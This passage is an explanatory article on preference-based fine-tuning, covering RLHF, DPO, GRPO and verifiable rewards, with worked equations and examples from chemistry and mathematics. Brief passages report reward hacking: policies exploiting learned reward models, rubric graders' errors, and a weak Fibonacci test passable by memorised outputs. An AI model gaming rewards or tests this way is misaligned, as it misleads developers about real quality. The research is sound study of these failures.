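# Using preference-based fine-tuning to optimise targets other than human preferences

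## What is preference-based fine-tuning, and where do the preferences enter?

Preference-based fine-tuning is a family of methods for adjusting a language model using comparisons between answers. A language model first learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training that makes the model useful, for example as an assistant that answers questions. In preference-based fine-tuning, the training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labelled, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the better ones.

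The best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Researchers built both for qualities that people recognise more easily than they define, such as helpfulness or good style. But a developer can also use a fact-checker, a test suite or a laboratory measurement, instead of a person, to pick the better answer, and then run the same training. Developers now do this to improve factual accuracy, correctness in mathematics and code, honesty, measured chemical properties, and calibration, which is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. It is useful to distinguish the target, which is the property the developer wants to increase, from the score, which is the number or label that represents it during training, because a model can improve on the score without improving on the target.

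The modern form of the method began with video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long, asked which showed the better behaviour, and trained agents on a reward function fitted to the replies. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment. Work on language models followed from 2019, at first on narrower tasks such as summarising (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI applied the method to general instructions. Labellers preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and OpenAI later trained ChatGPT in nearly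 the same way. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) then introduced DPO, which needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Developers of open models widely adopted it from late 2023.

### Policy, reward and penalty

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself according to a numerical reward. The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers. The probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Since a model produces an answer one token at a time, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a fixed starting model, usually a copy of the policy from before preference training. A *reward* $r(x,y)$ is a number assigned to an answer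 to a prompt, higher for better answers. A *comparison pair* consists of two answers to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, usually written $y_w$ and $y_l$ for winner and loser.

Training for reward alone would let the policy drift to wherever the reward happened to be high. RLHF therefore puts a price on distance from the reference policy, and measures that distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

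$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The formula takes the ratio of each answer's probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference policy, then averages the natural logarithm of that ratio over answers drawn from the current policy. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The *KL penalty* is this divergence times a constant, $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which leaves less room to increase reward.

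Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, so it becomes unreliable if the policy moves too far from them. Without the penalty, the policy may also collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

### RLHF step by step

RLHF normally starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 training prompts. The resulting supervised model was both the starting policy and the reference policy.

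Next, the developers sample several answers to each prompt from the model, and people judge them. In the simplest design, a labeller sees two answers and picks one. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. This is more efficient because a ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparison pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The collection covered about 33,000 prompts. Two labellers agreed on the same pair about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy, and the developers need some account of how noisy choices relate to an underlying quality.

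The usual account is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a reward and that the probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The log-odds that the labeller picks one answer over another equal the first answer's reward minus the second's. If the rewards are equal, the labeller picks each answer half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being picked, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

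To fit a *reward model*, developers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. If the reward model puts the chosen answer 1 above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31; if it has them the wrong way round by the same amount, the loss is 1.31. Only differences count. Adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt changes no predicted choice, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues simply shifted the scale until the labellers' own example answers averaged zero. Their fitted models were far from perfect predictors. In a test in which they held out one group of labellers at a time, the reward models predicted about 70% of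 the held-out group's choices, against 72% for the labellers who had supplied the training data.

Only after this does the policy itself change. The aim is to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

that is, expected reward minus the KL penalty, averaged over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts. Training runs in a loop. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model gives each answer a number, and the program subtracts $\beta\,(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ from it. A reinforcement learning algorithm then raises the probability of answers that did better than expected and lowers that of the rest. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update;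 later algorithms such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) work out "better than expected" in another way. No person judges anything in this loop. The roughly 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it carried no human labels at all. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the improved policy, fitting a new reward model and training again.

### The best policy for a given reward

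The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, spells out every line of it. Fix a prompt, and let $\rho(x,y)$ stand for the probability of an answer under $\pi$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The divergence is the average of $\log \rho$ over answers from $\pi$, so the quantity to maximise is the average, over the same answers, of

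$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \rho(x,y)$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into the problem of minimising the average of $\log \rho(x,y) - r(x,y)/\beta$. Now define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

The number $Z(x)$, called the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the minimisation leaves $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The probability it gives each answer is the reference probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$.

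For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Best probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The fourth column adds up to about 2.79, which is $Z$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the last column. Expected reward rises from 0.70 under the reference policy to 1.35. The divergence is 0.32, so the objective is 1.03. A policy that always gave answer C would get the full reward of 2, but its penalty would be $\log 5$, or 1.61, leaving an objective of 0.39. The reference policy has no penalty, so its objective is 0.70.

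Answer B loses a little probability even though its reward is above the reference policy's average, because an answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is 1.03 here. The result also depends strongly on $\beta$. When $\beta$ is 0.5, answer C takes 80% of the probability and expected reward reaches 1.76. When $\beta$ is 5, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26, and expected reward is only 0.83. The best policy only reweights answers the reference policy could already produce, so an answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero for any reward and any positive $\beta$.

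Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible string of tokens. RLHF instead approximates the solution by sampling, and how close it gets depends on the network and the optimiser. The formula also requires the KL penalty, so $\beta$ must be above zero. Lambert notes that many developers turn this penalty off when they train reasoning models on automatically checkable answers. Any policy that gives only top-reward answers is then optimal, however far it is from the reference policy.

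### From the closed form to DPO

RLHF goes from a reward to a policy. DPO rests on running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms of the closed form and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its own best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\rho^*$ is the ratio $\rho$ for the best policy $\pi^*$. In the toy case the logarithms of this ratio for A, B and C are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Adding $\log Z$, which is 1.03, returns the rewards 0, 1 and 2.

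The awkward term is $Z(x)$, for the reason just given. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers. When Rafailov and colleagues substituted the expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, the term cancelled:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho^*(x,y_1) - \beta \log \rho^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

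This expresses the probability of a label through policies alone. What remains is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and choose its parameters $\theta$ so that the labels in the data become as probable as possible. That gives the DPO loss, in which $\rho_\theta$ is the ratio for $\pi_\theta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

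It is the reward model's loss from RLHF with one substitution. Where the reward model's output stood, there is now the quantity

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y)$$

which is the *implicit reward*. An answer has a positive implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference policy, and a negative one if training has made it less probable. DPO therefore still fits a reward model, except that the reward model and the policy are the same network. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution costs no generality: under mild assumptions, for any reward function some policy has an implicit reward that differs from it by at most a constant for each prompt, and such a constant alters neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

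Training on a pair pushes the probability of the chosen answer $y_w$ up and that of the rejected answer $y_l$ down, with a weight proportional to $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. Before the first update, the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. The weight then falls towards zero for pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin, and rises for pairs in the wrong order. In experiments without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

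The smaller $\beta$ is, the more the odds between the two answers must change to produce a given gap between their implicit rewards. Predicting the chosen answer with 73% confidence takes a gap of 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds must then change by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which for answers 200 tokens long is a relative shift of around 5% per token. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can fall while both answers become less probable, provided that the rejected one's probability falls faster. Lambert describes this as one of the core problems of DPO.

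In return, developers need neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. DPO uses only the log-probabilities of existing answers under two models. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 compared model-written summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. It preferred DPO's summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for RLHF with PPO. According to Lambert, however, several later comparisons put reinforcement learning slightly ahead, and DPO is still used largely because it is simple.

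### On-policy and off-policy data

RLHF and DPO also differ in where their answers come from. *On-policy* data are answers sampled from the current policy, the model that the next update will change. *Off-policy* data come from any other source, such as an earlier version of the model, a different model, or people.

The reinforcement learning loop in RLHF is roughly on-policy, since PPO makes only a few updates on each batch before sampling a new one. Standard DPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs. The original recipe samples both answers in each pair from the reference policy, so the data start on-policy and become less so as the policy moves away from the reference. Developers often reuse public datasets instead, which makes the data off-policy from the start. For their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 conversations whose answers came from an unknown language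 model. To reduce the mismatch, they first trained a model to imitate the chosen answers and then used it as the reference policy.

Researchers also call training *online* when new answers and labels keep arriving during training, and *offline* when the data stay fixed. A single project can mix these categories. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT's reward model came from the supervised models and some came from policies already trained with PPO, while the policy itself learned from its own fresh answers. Either a person or a program can judge the answers, whether they are on-policy or off-policy.

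### Where human preference enters

Even the work that founded the field did not always use human labellers. Christiano and colleagues also ran their method with a "synthetic oracle", a program that immediately answered each requested comparison by naming the clip with the higher true reward in the game or simulation, or by declaring a tie if the rewards were equal. On the simulated robot tasks, they compared results from 700 human labels with results from 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels. They fitted the reward and trained the agent in the same way in both cases.

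Rafailov and colleagues likewise first tried DPO on a task without human labels. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using pairs of continuations labelled by a sentiment classifier, which chose the one it rated as more probably positive. The classifier provided a known true reward against which to check the optimisation, which human labels cannot do. Over 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO obtained the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier's ratings. The task was easy and the model small, but DPO succeeded in optimising a classifier's output rather than human preferences.

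No adjustment was necessary because the derivation of the best policy makes no assumption about where the reward comes from. Rafailov and colleagues state it "under any reward function", and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the best policy for whatever reward one supplies. The number in the exponent can be a reward model's estimate of human approval. It can also be 1 for a program that passes its tests and 0 for one that fails, or the measured solubility of a molecule. A developer who has a test result or measurement like these can use it directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, without comparisons or the Bradley-Terry model.

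When training uses comparisons, human preferences enter through the labels and through the Bradley-Terry assumption about how labels arise from rewards. A new labeller replaces the labels, but the assumption stays in the loss whether or not it suits that labeller. For example, a program that always picks the higher-scoring response does not fit Bradley-Terry, which assumes that the probability of choosing a response rises gradually with its reward advantage over the alternative.

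## How can another score replace the learned reward?

The most direct way to optimise a new target is to keep RLHF's reinforcement learning loop and change the source of the reward. The new reward can come from a language model that applies written principles, from a list of graded criteria, from a formula, or from a program that checks the answer.

### A model that judges by written principles

Anthropic introduced this approach to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started from a model that RLHF had already made helpful. They had it criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. That model produced two answers to each of about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour. A separate language model, the feedback model, then received a multiple-choice question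 made up of the prompt, both answers and one of 16 principles, drawn at random. Under one principle, the better answer is the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

The label comes from the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to the two options, rescaled to add up to 1. If the model gives option A a probability of 0.45 and option B 0.15, the label is 0.75 in favour of A. These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. The researchers mixed them with about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, fitted a reward model to the mixture and ran reinforcement learning as before. Constitutional AI therefore replaces human labellers only for harmlessness, and it keeps the learned reward model. People still write the principles, which Bai and colleagues admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way.

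Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as less harmful than models trained on human harm labels. But the researchers had told them to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive answers, whereas the people who made the older labels had probably favoured evasive answers. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of changing the labeller.

The reward model can also learn the feedback model's mistakes and overconfidence. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Restricting the labels to between 40% and 60% helped. Policies trained for too long became overly harsh or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers.

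### Rubrics

A rubric breaks the judgement into separate criteria, each with a weight. A grader, usually a language model, decides which criteria an answer meets. For example, a rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for recommending urgent care, 3 for naming the likely cause and 2 for plain language. An answer that recommends urgent care in plain language but doesn't name the cause would get 7 points out of 10, or a reward of 0.7. Some rubrics also give negative weights to undesirable properties, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

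Because the grader scores one answer at a time, developers don't need comparison pairs or a fitted reward model. In the training runs for *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), the policy generated eight answers to each query, and GPT-4.1-mini judged them criterion by criterion. Grading this many answers takes a lot of compute, so *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) uses an 8-billion-parameter grader trained to imitate a 32-billion-parameter one. The smaller grader marks every criterion as met or not met in a single pass.

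A grader can wrongly mark a criterion as met or unmet, and a policy can learn to exploit those errors. The rubric itself can also leave out something important or include a criterion that sounds sensible but does harm. In one test, *Rubrics on Trial* used Gemini-3.1-Pro to insert such a harmful criterion into rubrics, then checked whether another model could tell the altered rubric from the original.

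Developers of large models now use similar criteria. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all describe using rubrics in training or data pipelines, though often with few details. DeepSeek-V4's developers apply them to tasks that are hard to verify, and GLM-5's developers use them to assess qualities such as creativity and coherence in long dialogues.

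### Automatic metrics and verifiers

An automatic metric computes the reward from a formula. *SOLE-R1* (2026) trains a model to watch a robot on video and estimate how much of its task is complete. If the true progress is $p$ and the model's estimate is $\hat p$, the accuracy reward is

$$\alpha \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\hat p - p|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest possible reward and $\tau$ sets how fast the reward falls with error. An exact estimate earns $\alpha$, an error of $\tau$ earns 37% of it, and an error of $2\tau$ earns 14%, so the policy gets some credit for near misses.

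A metric can also measure similarity to a known answer. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, a method that trains models to repair software using a reward that compares their code with the correct repair. Because this reward measures similarity rather than correctness, it may give a low score to a good repair that looks different from the known one and a high score to a near copy with one fatal error.

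A verifier checks correctness more directly. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20. A program extracts the boxed number at the end of the model's answer, and the reward is 1 if that number is 77. For code, the verifier runs the model's function on inputs with known outputs. The reward is usually 1 only if every test passes, though some developers give partial credit for each test passed. Other verifiers check whether an answer obeys a constraint in the prompt, or whether a formal proof is valid.

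Training on such verdicts is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). When the reward is 1 or 0, the average reward is the probability that an answer passes, as *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) sets out. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats RLVR as a special case of a rubric, with one criterion, weighted 1.

A verifier can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, or accept a correct number that follows from faulty reasoning. Lambert's example tests a Fibonacci function only on the inputs 0, 1 and 10, so a function that merely stored those three results would pass. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that developers may want to reward style, consistency or length as well as correctness, and must then decide by how much.

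### The GRPO update step by step

PPO can use any of these scores, but much recent work uses GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to save memory. PPO compares each answer's reward with a prediction from a second network, the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO removes the value model and compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

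For each prompt, the current policy produces a group of $G$ answers, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for each answer, meaning how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

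Suppose a group has eight answers. Two are correct and earn 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433$, or +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433$, or −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
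|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in group |

Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards a rare success and strongly away from a rare failure. Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 10 would not change the advantages in the table, because the numerator and the standard deviation would both grow tenfold.

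The next step is to change the policy. Every token in an answer receives the whole answer's advantage. Let $u_{i,t}$ be the probability of token $t$ in answer $i$ under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that produced the group. The token contributes

$$\min\big(u_{i,t}\,A_i,\;\; \text{clip}(u_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where "clip" forces the ratio to stay between the two limits. GRPO averages these contributions over the tokens of each answer and then over the group, and adjusts the policy to increase the result. The ratio starts at 1. For a correct answer in the example, raising a token's probability increases its contribution from 1.73 until the ratio reaches $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the contribution stops growing at 2.08, so the update has no reason to push that token further. For a wrong answer, the incentive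 to lower a token's probability stops at $1-\varepsilon$.

GRPO subtracts any KL penalty from this objective, whereas PPO usually subtracts it from the rewards. The updated policy then generates responses to new prompts, and the cycle repeats.

A group whose answers are all right or all wrong gives no signal. Every reward equals the mean, so the numerator of every advantage is zero. The standard deviation in the denominator is also zero, and implementations such as the one in *Structure Over Scale* (2026) add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and only a KL penalty, if there is one, can still move the policy.

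This wastes a lot of computation on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. With groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, the figure is about 4%. *DAPO* (2025) addresses this by training only on groups that contain at least one right and one wrong answer. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) reports that filling a batch this way typically requires sampling three times as many answers as are used for training, and describes a more efficient version. Neither method helps with a problem that the policy never solves.

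### What changes from RLHF

With a verifier there is no reward model to fit. People contribute by writing problems, reference answers and tests instead of comparing answers.

If the reward is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest, the formula for the best policy simplifies to multiplying the reference probability of every accepted answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescaling. A reference policy that solves a problem 25% of the time would rise to 48% with $\beta$ at 1, and to over 99.9% with $\beta$ at 0.1. Accepted answers keep the same proportions relative to one another, so this policy doesn't favour elegant correct solutions over clumsy ones any more than the reference policy did.

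In practice the KL penalty is often weak or absent. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty only limited how far the policy moved between replacements. *DAPO* has no KL term, and neither does *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) drops the term to encourage exploration.

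A learned reward can become unreliable on unfamiliar answers, but this is less of a concern when a program applies the same test to every answer. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy also protects abilities that the verifier doesn't measure. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that without the penalty, a policy may drift into incoherent or irrelevant output. *Tulu 3* (2024) gives some evidence for this concern, since the models in its experiments that moved further from the starting policy usually had lower average scores across a broad set of evaluations. Some developers still keep the penalty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), which uses RLVR to make models forget selected material, includes it to stop the policy from moving too far from the original model.

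The reward is also sparse. A policy may write thousands of tokens and receive a single 1 or 0. GRPO then gives every token the same advantage, so a mistaken step in a response that reaches the right answer is reinforced along with the rest. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step, with each token's advantage equal to the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that followed. But scoring the steps required a learned model, which verifiers are used to replace.

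### RLVR from 2024 to 2026

Researchers trained language models on whether their answers were correct before the method had its present name. Lambert traces the idea to projects from 2022 and 2023 such as STaR and TRICE, which used known answers to encourage step-by-step reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* introduced the GRPO algorithm in February 2024 but still used a learned reward model. Training on about 144,000 questions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

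*Tulu 3* named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in November 2024. It replaced the reward model with a verifier that gave 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, and it used PPO instead of GRPO. The roughly 30,000 prompts came from GSM8K, MATH and a set of instructions with checkable constraints. Applied after DPO, RLVR raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. The model's average over all evaluations rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, and its safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The 70-billion-parameter model did not improve on GSM8K, where it already scored 93.5%.

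According to Lambert, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were the first models to use this kind of training successfully. *DeepSeek-R1* combined GRPO with rule-based checks at a much larger scale. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, with no examples of good answers to imitate. It produced 16 answers to each question, each up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to 65,536 later. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

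DeepSeek's developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. But rewarding only correct answers produced a model whose output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. For the full DeepSeek-R1, they added supervised training and learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. They used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final reinforcement learning stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

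Lambert lists 26 notable reports on reasoning models from 2025, many of which describe large-scale reinforcement learning. By 2026 developers were applying verifiable rewards well beyond school mathematics. Examples from that year include a robot-progress model (*SOLE-R1*), an enterprise model for images and text (*Yuan3.0 Flash*), and programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*).

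### Combining several scores

Most developers want more than one property, and the simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted sum. *DeepSeek-R1* gave equal weight to accuracy and format, with the format score requiring the model to put its reasoning between designated markers. To reduce language mixing, the developers later added a score for the proportion of words in the target language, so they were in effect optimising for correct answers in one language. This slightly lowered performance, but they kept the score because people found the output more readable.

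In GRPO, the effect of a reward's weight also depends on how much that reward varies within a group. Once every answer in the group has the right format, the format reward adds the same amount to each score and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean. Even a large weight on that reward then has no effect on the ranking or the advantages.

Adding scores together does not always help. *Tulu 3* added a reward model's score to the verifier's on GSM8K and found that the verifier alone gave better and less noisy results. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which using verifiable rewards for closed questions and rubric rewards for open ones did better than using either type alone. These findings are compatible because *Tulu 3* combined two scores on the same answer, while the later work used different scores for different kinds of question.

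Developers can use a hard constraint instead of a weight. Suppose one answer scores 1 for correctness and 0.2 for safety, while another scores 0.5 and 0.6. With equal weights, the averages are 0.6 and 0.55, so the less safe answer gets the higher reward. If the developer instead gives zero reward to any answer with a safety score below 0.5, the second answer gets the higher reward. The developer must then choose a threshold instead of a weight, and a strict threshold makes the reward sparser, since a group gives no training signal if none of its answers meet the threshold. A softer version applies the threshold to the policy's average safety score and raises the weight on safety during training whenever the average falls below it.

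Extra scores can also go into DPO and related methods. Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization*, kept the usual preference loss and added a term that makes the policy imitate answers with high auxiliary rewards. (The method in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) has the same name but combines existing preference data with online exploration.) A small value network estimates the auxiliary reward to expect for a prompt, and the added term weights each answer by

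$$\exp\big(\lambda\,(R(x,y) - V(x))\big)$$

where $R$ is the answer's total auxiliary reward, $V$ is the estimate and $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weight changes. With $\lambda$ at 5, an answer 0.2 above the estimate has a weight of 2.7, and one 0.2 below it has a weight of 0.37. The policy doesn't need to produce new answers during training.

In the main experiment, the auxiliary reward was 0.05 times a readability score plus 0.95 times a safety score from a toxicity classifier. The readability score ranged from 0 for text at a ninth-grade reading level to 1 for text at a fourth-grade level. A fall of 0.053 in the safety score would therefore cancel the gain from raising the readability score from 0 to 1. The weights reflect a judgement about how much safety is worth giving up for simpler language, and the data don't determine that judgement.

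With the preference loss alone, 35.7% of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model's answers were above ninth-grade level. The hybrid method reduced this to 24.4%. It also slightly improved GPT-4's ratings of overall quality and the safety results on the most toxic prompts, but by less than the margins of error. A version that dropped the preference loss and treated the human labels as one more reward cut the share of answers above ninth-grade level to 12.5% and roughly halved the safety violations. However, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the dataset's chosen ones only 30.6% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the hybrid. Badrinath and colleagues say one limitation of the method is that it is difficult to choose weights that give satisfactory results on every objective.

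## How are scores turned into comparisons, and what is lost?

A developer who has a numerical score for answers can also train with DPO. The developer samples several answers to each prompt, scores them, labels the higher-scoring answer in each pair as chosen, and runs DPO unchanged.

DPO doesn't sample answers during training, which saves money when answers are expensive to produce. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer research questions by searching the web. When they tried GRPO, 50 training steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. DPO needed no further searches once they had collected the search sessions to train on.

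### Molecules ranked by a computed property

Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters, so a language model trained on such strings can propose new molecules. Park, Sahni and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Optimization for Molecular Language Models*, sampled 100,000 molecules from a small model of this kind and checked each against a medicinal chemist's requirements. A molecule failed if, for example, it contained any of 91 undesirable substructures or weighed less than 300 or more than 600 daltons. DPO used the passing molecules as chosen examples and the failing ones as rejected examples. After this training, 93% of the model's molecules passed, up from 52%, and they were almost as varied as before.

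The other target was activity against EGFR, a protein involved in many cancers. Laboratories measure activity as the concentration of a compound that halves the protein's function, so a lower number means a more potent compound. Park and colleagues trained a classifier on 3,485 such measurements, counting compounds below 100 nanomolar as active and those above 500 as inactive. They used the classifier to label 100,000 generated molecules for DPO. After DPO, the share of molecules with predicted activity rose from 9% to 79%, but the share of valid strings fell from 94% to 87%, and the share of valid molecules that were unique fell from 93% to 76%. They suspect that DPO had too few positive examples, since only about 9% of the sampled molecules counted as active.

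They did not make or test the new molecules. The 79% is an estimate from the same classifier that supplied the training labels. Labels can also come directly from laboratory results. Widatalla, Rafailov and Hie (2024) trained a protein model, ProteinDPO, on pairs of protein variants ranked by measured stability, and it predicted stability better than the model they started from.

Park and colleagues point out that many chemical scores are continuous, and that reducing them to a ranking may lose important information. Their EGFR labels treat a compound that works at 1 nanomolar the same as one that works at 99, although the first is about a hundred times as potent.

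### Choosing which answers to pair

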